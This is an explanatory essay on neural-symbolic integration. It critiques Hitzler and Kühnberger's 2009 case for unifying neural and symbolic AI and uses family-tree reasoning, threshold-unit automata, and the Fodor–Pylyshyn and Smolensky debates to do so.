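# Neural-symbolic integration: the argument that neural and symbolic accounts of intelligence must be unified

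## The argument for unifying neural and symbolic AI

Neural-symbolic integration is a research programme in artificial intelligence (AI) that tries to combine two ways of building intelligent systems. A symbolic system stores facts and rules in a notation close to logic and derives conclusions from them step by step. An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections, and it learns from examples by adjusting the weights. Neural-symbolic integration is now also called "neurosymbolic AI".

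In *The Importance of Being Neural-Symbolic* (2009), Pascal Hitzler and Kai-Uwe Kühnberger argued that artificial general intelligence needs one body of theory and one kind of computational model for both neural and symbolic approaches. Artificial general intelligence is the attempt to build machines with human-like abilities instead of tools for single tasks. Hitzler and Kühnberger started from the fact that human minds run on neurons, while people describe and solve complex tasks with symbols. They wrote that the two perspectives were "substantially orthogonal" at the time, meaning that the methods and results of one had little bearing on the other.

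### One task, done both ways

Working out who is whose grandparent is a small task, and researchers on both sides have long used family trees as a test. A symbolic system handles it with a few lines of the kind that Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, takes as the standard form of logic programming:

- Parent(Alice, Bob)
- Parent(Bob, Charlie)
- Grandparent(x, z) ← Parent(x, y), Parent(y, z)

The first two lines are facts. The third is a rule, in which the arrow means "if", the comma means "and", and x, y and z are variables that can stand for anyone. Words such as Parent and Alice are symbols, which are discrete tokens that combine with others by rules that depend on their form and position. For example, Parent(Bob, Alice) uses the same tokens as the first line but means something else. The system can apply its rules to the known facts repeatedly until they produce nothing new, which is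 called forward chaining. It can also start from the question "is Alice a grandparent of Charlie?", find a rule whose left side fits, and search for facts that satisfy the right side, which is called backward chaining. Both procedures are sound, meaning that every answer follows logically from the facts and rules. The rule applies to families of any size, including people nobody had thought of when it was written.

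Inductive logic programming, a branch of symbolic AI, searches for rules that fit given examples, so a person need not write them by hand. Some of its newer systems use neural training for the search. One such system, ANDRE, received lists of mothers and fathers plus examples of grandparents. *ANDRE* (2026) reports that the system returned four readable rules, one for each combination of mother and father across the two generations.

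The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton tried a network on similar material forty years ago. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, took two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, with exactly the same shape. Together they held 104 facts about twelve relationships. Grandparent was not among them, but uncle and aunt were, and these need the same kind of chaining through a third person. The network had one input unit for each person and one for each relationship, several layers of units in between, and one output unit for each person who might be the answer. Every unit above the input does the same simple thing. It multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

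x_j = Σ_i w_ji · y_i, and y_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−x_j))

Here y_i is the output of unit i, and w_ji is the weight on its connection to unit j. The weights start at random values. For each training fact, the procedure compares the network's output with the correct answer and computes how much each weight contributed to the error E. It then changes each weight by −ε · ∂E/∂w, where ε is a small constant, to reduce the error. The method is called back-propagation because it carries the error backwards from the output layer to the input.

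Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts, in 1,500 passes, and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in another. Eight answers are weak evidence of generalisation, and the features the network learned are more telling. The input for each person passed through a layer of only six units. After training, one of these units mainly separated the English from the Italians, another tracked a person's generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. No training fact mentioned generations or branches. The network learned these features because they made the facts easier to predict.

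The pattern over those six units is a distributed representation, meaning that many units together encode a person and no single unit stands for that person. The opposite is a local representation, which *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines as one computing element for each entity, as in the network's input layer. Distributed patterns let the network apply what it learns about one person to similar people. But they also mean that nobody can point to the place where the network keeps its rule about aunts. Hinton remarked that scientists would not normally be satisfied with a theory that consisted of a very large number of statistical "laws".

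The two treatments are closer in their mathematics than they look. Domingos points out that a relation such as Parent is also a table of zeros and ones, with P(x, y) = 1 when x is a parent of y. The rule for grandparents then becomes a matrix product followed by a threshold:

G(x, z) = H( Σ_y P(x, y) · P(y, z) )

The function H turns any positive number into 1 and everything else into 0. For Alice and Charlie, the only nonzero term is the one through Bob, 1 · 1, so G = 1. For Alice and Bob, every term is zero, so G = 0. A simple neural unit also computes a weighted sum followed by a threshold. But a person who already knew the rule wrote this formula by putting it in another notation, so nothing in it was learned.

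Learning the relation so that it holds for every family is harder. *Neural Logic Machines* (2019) describes networks whose wiring follows the form of logical rules, trained on family trees of 20 people and tested on trees of 100. It reports that they scored 100 per cent, as did another system built around logical rules, while a more conventional neural baseline did worse. A perfect score on samples doesn't prove that a network has learned the relation for every family, but Hara and Watanabe (2026) provided such a proof in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*. They trained small networks on the grandparent relation and extracted a logical formula from each. In nine of ten runs, they proved that the network behaves exactly as the formula does and that the formula is equivalent to the definition of a grandparent, for families of any size. The check was inconclusive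 in the tenth. The method had some help, since an operation for chaining two relations was built into the networks and the checking program was given the target formula from the start.

A large language model (LLM) is a very large neural network trained to predict text. Its inputs and outputs are words, which are symbols, but everything in between is numbers. Robert Wright writes in *The God Test*, excerpted in Fortune (2026), that such models begin training with nothing like a dictionary and end it with a nuanced system for representing what words mean. Hinton sees them as descendants of the small networks of the 1980s. R&D World reported that he called them the best available model of how people understand language, and said of the researchers who explain language by symbolic rules that "they could never make it work".

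### Where the programme came from

The idea of relating neural and symbolic AI is as old as artificial neural networks. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of simple threshold units can carry out elementary logic. According to Bader and Hitzler in *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, AI research then concentrated on purely symbolic methods for decades, and few people pursued the idea. Back-propagation made learning in networks practical in the 1980s, and industrial uses in speech, images and fault diagnosis soon followed.

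As neural networks succeeded, two drawbacks became clear. A trained network kept its knowledge in its weights, where nobody could inspect or reuse it, and experts who already knew something about a problem had no good way to build that knowledge into the network. In the 1990s, several groups therefore built the first systems that translated rules into a network, trained it on data, and in some cases extracted new rules from it. Bader and Hitzler call this loop the neural-symbolic learning cycle.

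The field has had a regular meeting since 2005, when Hitzler, Artur d'Avila Garcez and Jeff Elman organised the first Workshop on Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, held on 1 August at the IJCAI conference in Edinburgh. The one-day workshop had two keynote lectures and eight shorter talks, three of them co-written by Hitzler. When Hitzler and Kühnberger wrote their position paper four years later, they were addressing AGI researchers on behalf of this small community. The workshop has since grown into an annual conference. Hitzler was among the editors of the *Proceedings of The 19th International Conference on Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, 2025), and Passerini's *CFP* (2026) called for papers for the twentieth meeting, in Lisbon that September.

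### The argument of 2009

The paper does not number its steps. Set out in order, they are these:

1. The mind is physically neural.
2. People model complex tasks and human thinking with symbols, and no viable alternative exists.
3. The neural and the symbolic approach are orthogonal to each other in the current state of their disciplines.
4. Humans nevertheless do symbolic work, and they do it with neurons.

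Therefore, significant progress towards AGI requires the unification of neural and symbolic approaches, in theories and in computational models.

These statements differ in kind. Hitzler and Kühnberger present the first two as "obvious observations", and premise 1 fits that description. But they add to it the advice that anyone who wants AGI cannot expect to ignore the neural side. This is a claim about method, and biology alone does not support it.

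Premise 2 makes two claims. The first, that scientists use logic, grammars, graphs and trees to describe complex tasks, is a fact about their practice. The second, that nothing else is adequate, describes only the methods available in 2009. Hitzler and Kühnberger qualify it with the words "at present", so it can become outdated even if it was correct then.

Premise 3 is also a report on the field, and the argument depends mostly on it. "Orthogonal" means that the methods and results of one approach hardly bear on the other, not that the two contradict each other. Hitzler and Kühnberger give three reasons: neural systems are hard, perhaps impossible, to understand in symbolic terms; it is unclear how symbolic processing in general emerges from neural systems; and the kind of symbolic knowledge that AGI needs was far beyond the artificial neural networks of the day.

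In *Facets of Artificial General Intelligence*, published in a German AI journal, Hitzler and Kühnberger (2009) listed among the weaknesses of networks a lack of memory, trouble with complex data structures, and the difficulty of using one fixed network for several different computations. They attributed these weaknesses to the fact that a network's inputs and outputs are flat lists of numbers, whereas logic builds complex expressions out of simpler ones, to any depth. In the grandparent rule, for example, the expression "Parent(x, y), Parent(y, z)" is made of parts that each have a position. A list of numbers has no such structure unless the network encodes it somehow.

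Premise 4 is also an observation, and it is hard to dispute. People use their brains to do algebra, follow legal codes and draw family trees.

Hitzler and Kühnberger offer the conclusion as a conjecture that they believe, and in the journal article they find it "hard to believe" that AGI could advance much if unification failed. They also believed that the work was "timely and feasible", though the state of the art they described was less encouraging. The systems of the 1990s could handle only propositional logic, which treats "Alice is a parent of Bob" as one indivisible statement and so cannot express a rule about all x, y and z. Systems for first-order logic, which has variables, had appeared only in the preceding few years. Hitzler and Kühnberger called these a conceptual breakthrough but "severely limited in their scope and applicability", with no straightforward way to improve them.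 They knew of no work in the area, including their own, whose main motive was AGI. The studies that came from neuroscience did not yet deal with higher thought in any reasonable sense.

These admissions support premise 3, since they show how little the two sides had exchanged. But they make the claim of feasibility harder to defend, because it rests on a few systems that could not yet do much.

### From brains to machines

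The weakest point of the argument is the step from premise 4 to the conclusion. A brain that handles symbols proves that some neural system can, but not that engineers must understand how before they can build another one. Evolution produced the brain without any theory of how it handles symbols.

The brain's example also doesn't show that a machine must acquire symbolic abilities the way the brain does. Hinton's family-tree network discovered generations and family branches through back-propagation, which Hinton stressed is quite unlike anything known to occur in the brain, because it sends signals backwards through the connections and uses the units differently on the backward pass. The network is only a toy, and its last four answers were not all correct in both runs, but it did learn useful structure by a method that was neither the brain's own nor derived from a theory of how neurons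 support symbols. A bigger network might learn much more of what people do with symbols in the same way.

A further premise would close the gap, such as that nobody can build an ability into a machine without understanding how brains produce it, or that AGI must work the way people do. Hitzler and Kühnberger defend neither. They come closest to the second when they call human neurophysiology and cognition "role models" for AGI, but they define AGI by human-like abilities, and a machine can have those abilities without working the way people do.

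The journal article gives another, better reason, which is that symbolic and neural methods have complementary strengths and weaknesses, and an AGI needs the strengths of both. Gust, Krumnack and colleagues, including Kühnberger, spell out the contrast in *The Role of Logic in AGI Systems*, a paper from the same 2009 conference. They list the strengths of symbolic methods as productivity, recursion and compositionality, which together make it possible to build endless new expressions from known parts. They list those of neural methods as robustness, learning and adaptivity. In their account, neural methods are opaque and do badly at higher cognitive abilities, while symbolic methods do badly at lower ones, such as vision and motor control.

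This reason does not depend on any claim about brains. However, it supports combining neural and symbolic methods, which is a weaker demand than unifying them. Four years earlier, Bader and Hitzler had distinguished hybrid systems, in which a network and a separate symbolic component work side by side and exchange results, from integrated systems, in which a single network processes the symbolic knowledge itself. A hybrid system could have the strengths of both methods even if the theories behind them remained as separate as before.

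The conclusion looks more reasonable as a research bet. In 2009 no network came close to human reasoning, no symbolic system learned the way people do, and only the brain was known to do both. Researchers had no working alternative, so studying how the brain does it was a sensible strategy, and "requires" could be read as an overstatement of "is our best chance". That defence holds only while premise 3 is true. If ordinary training on enough examples gave networks the symbolic abilities that Hitzler and Kühnberger found missing, the case for waiting on a theory would mostly disappear.

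### Three meanings of "must converge"

Hitzler and Kühnberger also wrote that AI, neuroscience, psychology and computational linguistics will have to "converge substantially" before anyone can build human-like systems. This demand can concern nature, theory or engineering, and the evidence for it differs greatly among the three.

In nature, there is nothing left to unify, because neurons already carry out human reasoning, such as working out that Alice is Charlie's grandmother, however that reasoning is best described. Premises 1 and 4 establish only this.

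Convergence in theory would mean a single account that explains how activity in a network, living or artificial, amounts to following a rule, and that lets scientists translate between the two descriptions. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017), a survey, puts a unifying view of logic and networks first among the field's goals, which also include understanding cognition. It reports that neural and symbolic models can compute the same things, at least in practice. But almost all such results are "only existential": they establish that a network has a symbolic counterpart without giving a way to find it. Hara and Watanabe provided a small example of what is missing when they extracted a formula for the grandparent relation from a circuit and proved that the two agree. Their circuits have at most twelve hidden units, and nobody has done anything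 similar for a brain.

The last goal in the 2017 survey is to engineer better tools for learning and reasoning. For this goal, convergence means that an AI system needs both neural and symbolic processing to work well enough. Researchers can test this claim by building systems, and a hybrid system would meet the requirement as well as an integrated one. A failure in theory would not settle the claim.

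Hitzler and Kühnberger ask for unification in "theories and computational models", so they claim the second and third kinds of convergence, but premises 1 and 4 give evidence only for the first. In November 2025, 23 researchers in the field reviewed its progress at a seminar. Thanapalasingam, ten Teije and van Harmelen reported in *A Roadmap Towards Practical Applications of Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning* that systems which join neural and symbolic methods seamlessly, at scale and in real applications, remain "an open challenge". LLMs were developed before that challenge was met. Anyone who counts them as significant progress towards general intelligence must either give up the 2009 conclusion as it stands or show that training has produced inside them the unification that theory did not supply. The seminar's participants cited LLMs as evidence that networks alone still reason poorly,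 but also saw them as new material to combine with symbolic methods.

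## What follows from the mind being implemented in neurons

Premise 1 of the 2009 argument is that the mind is physically neural. Hitzler and Kühnberger word it as a claim about implementation, the relation between a computation and the lower-level process that carries it out. Hardly anyone in AI or psychology disputes the premise, but researchers disagree about how much the lower-level process matters to a theory of the computation.

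The neuroscientist David Marr supplied the usual vocabulary for this dispute in 1982, and Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, set it out with his own example of bird flight. One kind of explanation is about aerodynamics and why wings produce lift. Another is about feathers, muscles and bones, and how they work together in an actual bird. For minds, Marr distinguished three levels:

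- **Computational:** what problem does the system solve, and what would the ideal solution be?
- **Algorithmic:** what representations and steps does the system use to reach or approximate that solution?
- **Implementation:** what physical parts carry out those steps?

A machine might read a string of a's and b's and report whether the number of b's is odd. This describes the machine at the computational level. One algorithm for the task counts all the b's and divides by two at the end. Another flips a switch at each b without keeping count. Either algorithm could run on transistors, relays or neurons.

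### A two-state machine made of neurons

The machine with the switch is a finite automaton: it has a fixed number of states, and its next state depends only on its present state and input. Finite automata are among the simplest symbolic systems, and the first link between symbolic systems and neural networks was made with them.

*A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) describes a simplified neuron that either fires or stays silent. It fires when a fixed number of excitatory contacts from other neurons are active at nearly the same time, unless a single inhibitory signal blocks it. The only significant delay is at the contacts between cells, and the wiring never changes. Under these assumptions, "neuron 3 fires at time t" is either true or false, and the wiring determines how its truth depends on which other neurons fired earlier.

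McCulloch and Pitts tried this on an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but cold if it stays longer. In their network, the neuron for felt heat fires if the skin's heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. The neuron for felt cold fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. A logical formula thus describes the network completely and is enough to build it from.

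The modern version of such a neuron is a threshold unit, which outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise. Hitzler (2012) gives weights and thresholds for three logical operations. An "and" unit has two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, so it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. An "or" unit has the same weights and a threshold of 0.5, so it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. A "not" unit has a weight of −1 and a threshold of −0.5, so it outputs 1 only when its input is 0.

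The example automaton of Bader and Hitzler has two states, q0 and q1. It arrives in q1 if it was in q1 and reads an a, or if it was in q0 and reads a b. In the other two cases it arrives in q0. The letter a therefore leaves the state alone and b flips it, so this is the machine that tracks whether the number of b's is odd. The network for it needs one "and" unit for each pairing of a state with a letter, which makes four, and one "or" unit for each state. The "or" unit for q1 receives signals from the pairs (q1, a) and (q0, b), and the one for q0 from (q0, a) and (q1, b). Both "or" units send their output back to the "and" units, so that the network remembers its state. If it starts in q0 and reads the string abba, this happens:

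| Letter | State before | "And" unit that fires | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | q0 | (q0, a) | q0 |
| b | q0 | (q0, b) | q1 |
| b | q1 | (q1, b) | q0 |
| a | q0 | (q0, a) | q0 |

At each letter, one "and" unit has a sum of 1 + 1 = 2, which is above the threshold of 1.5, so it fires. The other three have sums of 1 or 0 and do not fire. The network ends in q0, which is correct because the string has two b's.

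The same construction works for any finite automaton. Marvin Minsky's proof, which *Minsky's neural automata* (2002) summarises, uses one detector unit for every pairing of a state with an input symbol, plus one unit for every output symbol. An automaton with 1,000 states that reads 26 letters would need 26,000 detectors, which is a large number but possible in principle.

Conversely, a network of n threshold units can be described as an automaton. Each of its 2ⁿ possible firing patterns is a state, and the current pattern and input determine the next pattern. The six units above have 64 possible patterns, most of which never occur.

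Bader and Hitzler credit both directions to McCulloch and Pitts, but the 1943 proofs are complete only for networks without loops. McCulloch and Pitts admitted that they had presented the argument for looped networks "very sketchily". The logician Stephen Kleene found that part of their paper obscure and worked the matter out afresh. In *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (1951), he proved that networks can recognise, by firing a particular neuron, every history of input that can be described by combining patterns of fixed length with "or", "followed by" and repetition. Programmers now call such descriptions regular expressions. Kleene also proved that no finite digital automaton can recognise any other histories.

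That connects the neural and the symbolic, and the connection was more than half a century old when Hitzler and Kühnberger called the two sides orthogonal. But it is limited. A finite automaton cannot check whether every opening bracket in a string of any length has a closing partner, because it would have to remember an unlimited number of open brackets. The grandparent rule, which sets no limit on the size of the family, also needs more than a fixed number of states. Networks can do more if their units take a continuous range of values. Siegelmann (1996) reports a proof that networks of one such type can simulate Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory.

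Kvasnicka and Pospichal (2013) concluded from the two theorems that the symbolic and subsymbolic approaches to the human mind are "mutually equivalent", which does not follow. The theorems are about which outputs a system gives for which inputs, and two systems can agree on all of these while working in different ways, as the counting machine and the switching machine do. The states of an automaton are also bare labels. Nothing inside q1 corresponds to a subject or a verb, whereas symbolic theories of thought are mostly about expressions that have parts. McCulloch and Pitts were more careful. They showed that a network that learns by changing its connections has an equivalent with fixed connections and extra loops, but warned that neither of them took the formal equivalence for "a factual explanation" of learning.

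### Three views of how symbols relate to neurons

Networks can carry out symbolic processes, so a mind made of neurons might still be symbolic. In 1988, the main dispute became whether the mind is in fact symbolic.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that neural networks at most implement a symbolic mind. They compare two simple machines that can infer A from "A and B". One is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The other writes expressions on a tape, and whenever it finds one of the form "P and Q", it writes P. In the tape machine, the expression "A and B" contains A as a part, and the rule depends on that form, so it applies equally to "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)". In the network, "A and B" is only a label for the human reader. Swapping the labels would not change how the network runs, and each new inference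 needs its own connection. Fodor and Pylyshyn think that human thought works like the tape machine, mainly because people who can think one thing can also think thoughts with a related structure. In their view, neurons matter to psychology only in the way that quantum mechanics does, by making the basic operations possible.

Networks can be less crude than the one in this comparison. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied that many connectionists, the researchers who model the mind with networks, had tried to build structured representations, although Fodor and Pylyshyn assume that connectionists do without them.

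In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) argues that symbolic descriptions of the mind are approximations. People follow some rules deliberately, as when a beginner applies a rule of grammar. His main claim is that the rest of thinking, which is fast and intuitive, is done by a network whose units stand for features much finer than the concepts people can name. A network that forms the past tense of "go", for example, may represent the word as a large pattern over features such as a rounded sound between a front sound and a back one. No complete and precise account of such a network exists in terms of words and rules, but rules still describe roughly what it does, much as classical mechanics roughly describes a world that obeys quantum mechanics.

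Smolensky accepts that symbolic machines and neural networks can simulate each other, but denies that this settles the dispute, which is about the level at which the exact laws hold. When an ordinary computer runs a neural network, the program manipulates symbols, but they stand for activation values and connection strengths rather than concepts such as "verb" or "grandparent". Fodor and Pylyshyn place the exact laws at the level of concepts, while Smolensky places them below that level but above the level of individual neurons.

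The most radical view is that psychology can drop symbols altogether. Its best-known inspiration is the past-tense network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland published in 1986, which learned to turn the sounds of English verbs into the sounds of their past tenses. Traditional accounts had a rule for "walked" and a stored exception for "went". Rumelhart had written in 1984 that a single process, made up of many small interactions, should produce both regular and irregular cases. If that is right, the rule is a useful summary for linguists but plays no part in what happens in the head. A theory without rules can still have representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that Rumelhart and McClelland were as committed to internal representations as anyone, since every unit or pattern in their networks stands for something. They also found Rumelhart's remark less daring than it sounds, because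 nobody who believes in symbols denies that the same neurons produce "walked" and "went".

Ordinary behaviour does not easily decide between these views. Griffiths and colleagues note that people's knowledge of the world interferes with their judgements of whether an argument is logically valid. Smolensky would expect this, since on his account people satisfy many soft constraints at once and match the rules of logic only in the ideal case. But a defender of symbolic minds can keep the rules and attribute the interference to memory limits or a competing process. Griffiths and colleagues suspect that the truth about artificial networks lies somewhere between implementation and elimination, and they observe that the field still lacks a good theory of when one system counts as implementing another.

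All three views accept that the mind runs on neurons, but they have very different consequences for the 2009 argument. If networks merely implement a symbolic mind, AI researchers can write the symbolic program directly and leave neuroscience to explain how neurons run it. If symbols can be eliminated, a theory of the mind has nothing symbolic to unify with networks. Only the approximation view makes a joint theory essential, because on that view the network is needed to get behaviour exactly right and the symbols are needed to explain why behaviour is roughly lawful. Premise 1 alone gives no reason to prefer that view.

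Griffiths and colleagues keep both vocabularies but apply them to different things. In their account, symbolic systems describe the problems that minds have to solve, which is Marr's computational level, while networks describe the processes that approximately solve them. A grammar would then correctly describe what a speaker must master, even if nothing in the speaker's head resembled it. This is a much weaker form of unification than the single kind of computational model that Hitzler and Kühnberger asked for.

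### Whether AI can ignore neurons

The standard objection to the advice to attend to the neural side is that computations are independent of their substrate, the physical material that carries them out. McCulloch and Pitts had already shown a strong form of this, that for any behaviour in their class, indefinitely many networks produce it. Their network for the cold illusion was one candidate among many, and they remarked that nobody can infer the network from the behaviour alone. If the same computation can run on many different networks, and on a laptop, then an engineer who knows the computation does not need to know about neurons.

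Even if neurons can run every algorithm in principle, they can run only some of them fast enough to match human performance. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard put the limit at about 100 sequential steps for a task that people do in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and people recognise a familiar word or face in a few hundred milliseconds. At 5 milliseconds per step, half a second allows 100 steps. A program that compared a word on the page with each of 50,000 stored words in turn would take 250 seconds at that speed. It would take 25 seconds even at half a millisecond per step, which McCulloch and Pitts gave as the minimum delay at a synapse, so the brain does not recognise words that way.

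What the brain can do in 100 steps depends on how much it does at once. Feldman and Ballard modelled how people see the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that can be seen in either of two orientations. In their network, units stand for the visual features of each reading. Units for the same reading excite each other, and units for rival features inhibit each other. All the units work at the same time, and the network settles into one reading without a central program that checks the features one by one.

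Computing quickly takes more units, and Kleene's theorems make it possible to calculate how many. Kleene proved that a network can recognise any pattern of fixed length two steps after the pattern ends, provided that the pattern includes some firing. His general method gives each input history that fits the pattern its own "and" unit. Two input neurons watched over three moments have 2⁶ = 64 possible histories. Kleene's example is the event that the second neuron fired one moment ago, or fired two moments ago and is silent now. Of the 64 histories, 40 fit, so the method uses 40 "and" units, although a better-designed network needs only one. A judgement that depends on 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible histories, while a human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. A brain therefore has too few neurons for a table of every case, and it also has too little time for a long chain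 of steps. It has to run many algorithms at once, and they have to exploit the structure of the problem.

The limit on serial steps is good evidence about how people think. It rules out long serial programs for quick judgements, but not parallel symbolic ones, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory allows operations on symbols to happen either one at a time or all together. The limit therefore doesn't settle whether symbolic or network accounts are right. It also matters less for slow thinking. Someone who spends ten minutes on an algebra problem has time for 120,000 steps of 5 milliseconds, which is ample for working through rules in order.

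For AI the argument is weaker still, since an ordinary processor carries out billions of steps per second and can search 50,000 words before a neuron has fired once. The chips on which companies train LLMs do favour networks, because they do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel, but this is an engineering constraint that doesn't depend on brains being built from neurons. Kleene did suggest one way the substrate could matter to both brains and machines. He expected that analog mechanisms, which work with continuous quantities, might prove necessary for some behaviour, or at least use fewer resources. His example was breathing, which the brain mostly regulates by responding to carbon dioxide levels in the blood. A digital system could approximate this, but the analog one may remain the simplest and most efficient.

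### Two meanings of "neural"

The 2009 argument also uses "neural" in two senses. Premise 1 is about the network of neurons that neuroscientists study. A few lines later, Hitzler and Kühnberger discuss the limits of "current artificial neural approaches", and the progress they describe consists almost entirely of artificial networks that process logic. Evidence about one kind of network is not evidence about the other. Four years earlier, Bader and Hitzler had distinguished the two, calling a system "neuronal" if its units closely resemble biological neurons and "connectionist" if no such resemblance is claimed.

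The people who built the early theory acknowledged that their models differed from real nerve nets. Kleene thought it implausible that any of the simple models fitted real nerve nets exactly, and noted that the theory assumed neurons never malfunction. McCulloch and Pitts's model has fixed wiring, so it also leaves out learning as it happens in animals, which they took to be a physical change that persists through sleep and even coma.

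Smolensky compared cortex with the artificial networks of his day feature by feature. Both have large numbers of continuously varying quantities, complex interactions, and adjustable connections that hold the knowledge. But neurons sit in physical space, with dense connections to their neighbours and orderly maps to distant regions, whereas the units of a network have no location. Neurons also send discrete pulses over long distances, combine their inputs in intricate ways and use many kinds of signal, while the artificial units pass on continuous values, add up their inputs and use one kind of signal. He concluded that such networks "should not be viewed as neural models", and noticed that they were becoming less like the brain as designers sought more computing power. Even so, they had more in common with cortex than symbolic programs did.

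The fact that brains run on neurons supports artificial networks only to the extent that the two share whatever makes brains intelligent, and they are not known to share back-propagation, for example. Hitzler and Kühnberger seem to have seen part of this problem, since they recommended work on networks with a stronger basis in neuroscience, such as those whose units fire in separate spikes.

Recordings from living brains bear on premise 1 more directly, and Fodor and Pylyshyn made their own view specific enough for recordings to test. They hold that the parts of a thought correspond to real physical structures. Suppose F gives the brain state for each expression. Then there must be some physical relation B such that, for any P and Q,

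F(P and Q) = B(F(P), F(Q))

The formula applies twice in "(A and B) and C", and the relation B must be the same both times, or at least work in the same way. An experimenter who recorded from enough cells could test whether moving an item to a new position changes the activity for that item in the same way, whatever the item is.

In 1988 Smolensky thought that neuroscience was a long way from such tests, because neuroscientists knew much about how the brain is wired but little about how its activity unfolds. He compared the situation to modelling the solar system with extensive data on the planets' coloured bands but no knowledge of Newton's laws. By 2009 the methods for recording neural activity were much better, and Hitzler and Kühnberger counted them among the causes of the new interest in AGI. Finding structured activity would still not be enough to confirm the symbolic view, because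 Fodor and Pylyshyn require that the physical counterparts of symbols, and the way they are combined, cause the person's behaviour. A structure that scientists could decode from the recordings but that the rest of the brain never used would not meet this requirement.

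## Whether complex tasks need symbols

Premise 2 of the 2009 argument is that people model complex tasks with symbols and have no viable alternative. Hitzler and Kühnberger had formal models in mind. The premise can mean four different things, depending on what the symbols are for:

- People need symbols to describe the task.
- A system can learn the task only from data that a symbolic system produced.
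- The system that does the task must store and transform symbols internally.
- The system needs symbols as an outside aid, such as written notes or a program that it can run.

The 2009 wording supports only the claim about description. Describing a system with symbols doesn't show that the system uses them, just as describing a planet's orbit with equations doesn't show that the planet solves them. The conclusion that AI must unify neural and symbolic methods is about how to build machines, so it needs at least one of the other three claims.

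### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (1976), who had written some of the earliest problem-solving programs, argue that an intelligent system must be a physical symbol system. They define this as a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, and arranges them into larger structures called expressions. The machine also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions.

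Such a system must be able to designate objects with expressions and to interpret expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. The system interprets an expression by carrying out the process that the expression designates. In the family-tree program, the symbol Alice gives access to everything the program has stored about Alice, and the grandparent rule is an expression that the program can carry out. Newell and Simon also require that a symbol can designate any expression, that expressions last until something changes them, and that the system can hold an essentially unlimited number of them. The two-state machine that tracks whether a string has an odd number of b's does not qualify, because it stores only one bit and builds no expressions.

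The hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that people can organise any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence.

Newell and Simon offered three kinds of evidence. To show that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence, they pointed to two decades of programs for puzzles, scheduling, language and chess. The chess programs had gone from merely playing legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. To show that symbol systems are necessary, they cited studies in which researchers asked people to think aloud while solving problems, then wrote symbolic programs that modelled what people did. Finally, they argued that no rival theory was specific enough to test.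 The main rivals, behaviourism and Gestalt psychology, had never shown that their mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks.

Hitzler and Kühnberger's "no viable alternative" is the same negative argument that Newell and Simon made 33 years earlier, and it fails once a viable alternative appears. Newell and Simon accepted that their hypothesis could be false. They compared it to the germ theory of disease, which remains useful although many diseases have no germ. The comparison is too generous because their definition of "necessary" allows no exceptions, so one generally intelligent system that was not a symbol system would refute the claim that symbol systems are necessary for general intelligence.

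### The argument from economy

The best reason to expect symbols in any capable system is that a few symbols and rules can express a very large number of things. With 100 nouns, 20 verbs and a rule that combines them as subject, verb and object, a speaker can build 100 × 20 × 100 = 200,000 sentences, such as "cats chase dogs". A system that stored every sentence whole would need 200,000 entries instead of 120 words and one rule. Adding ten adjectives, with at most one before each noun, gives 1,100 ways to fill each noun position, so 130 words yield 24.2 million sentences. A verb such as "knows", which can take a whole sentence as its object, removes the limit, because "Mary knows that cats chase dogs" can follow "John knows that".

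These numbers prove that a system which handles all the sentences must reuse parts, but not that the parts must be symbols. Hinton's family-tree network reused features such as a person's generation, which it had learned to represent as activity levels. LLMs do something similar on a far larger scale. According to Griffiths and colleagues, about 67 per cent of the sentences that GPT-2, an early LLM, generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. A table of stored sentences could not produce them. LLMs also generally follow the rules of syntax in new sentences, so errors do not explain the novelty.

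The unlimited part of the argument is harder to test. Many standard networks do badly on sequences longer than those they trained on, which a rule would handle easily. But people also lose track of sentences such as "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", and linguists usually blame limited memory rather than a missing rule. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the same explanation applies to some of the networks' failures. They also report that special training and better ways of encoding a word's position have considerably improved performance on long sequences. So economy is a reason to favour systems that recombine parts, but it doesn't establish whether those parts must be symbols.

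### Describing a task and doing it

Chess can be described exactly in symbols. A few pages of rules define the game, and anyone who knows them can check whether a position is checkmate. Newell and Simon used chess to distinguish a test that recognises a solution from a generator that proposes candidates, both of which a problem needs. Chess has a simple test for victory, but no known generator produces only winning moves, so players and programs have to try out moves and estimate which are promising. A task can therefore have a perfect symbolic description and still be very hard to perform.

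Recognising a cat in a photograph does not fit the claim that complex tasks need symbols. Nobody has written a usable definition of a cat in terms of pixel colours, and engineers teach a network the task by showing it examples.

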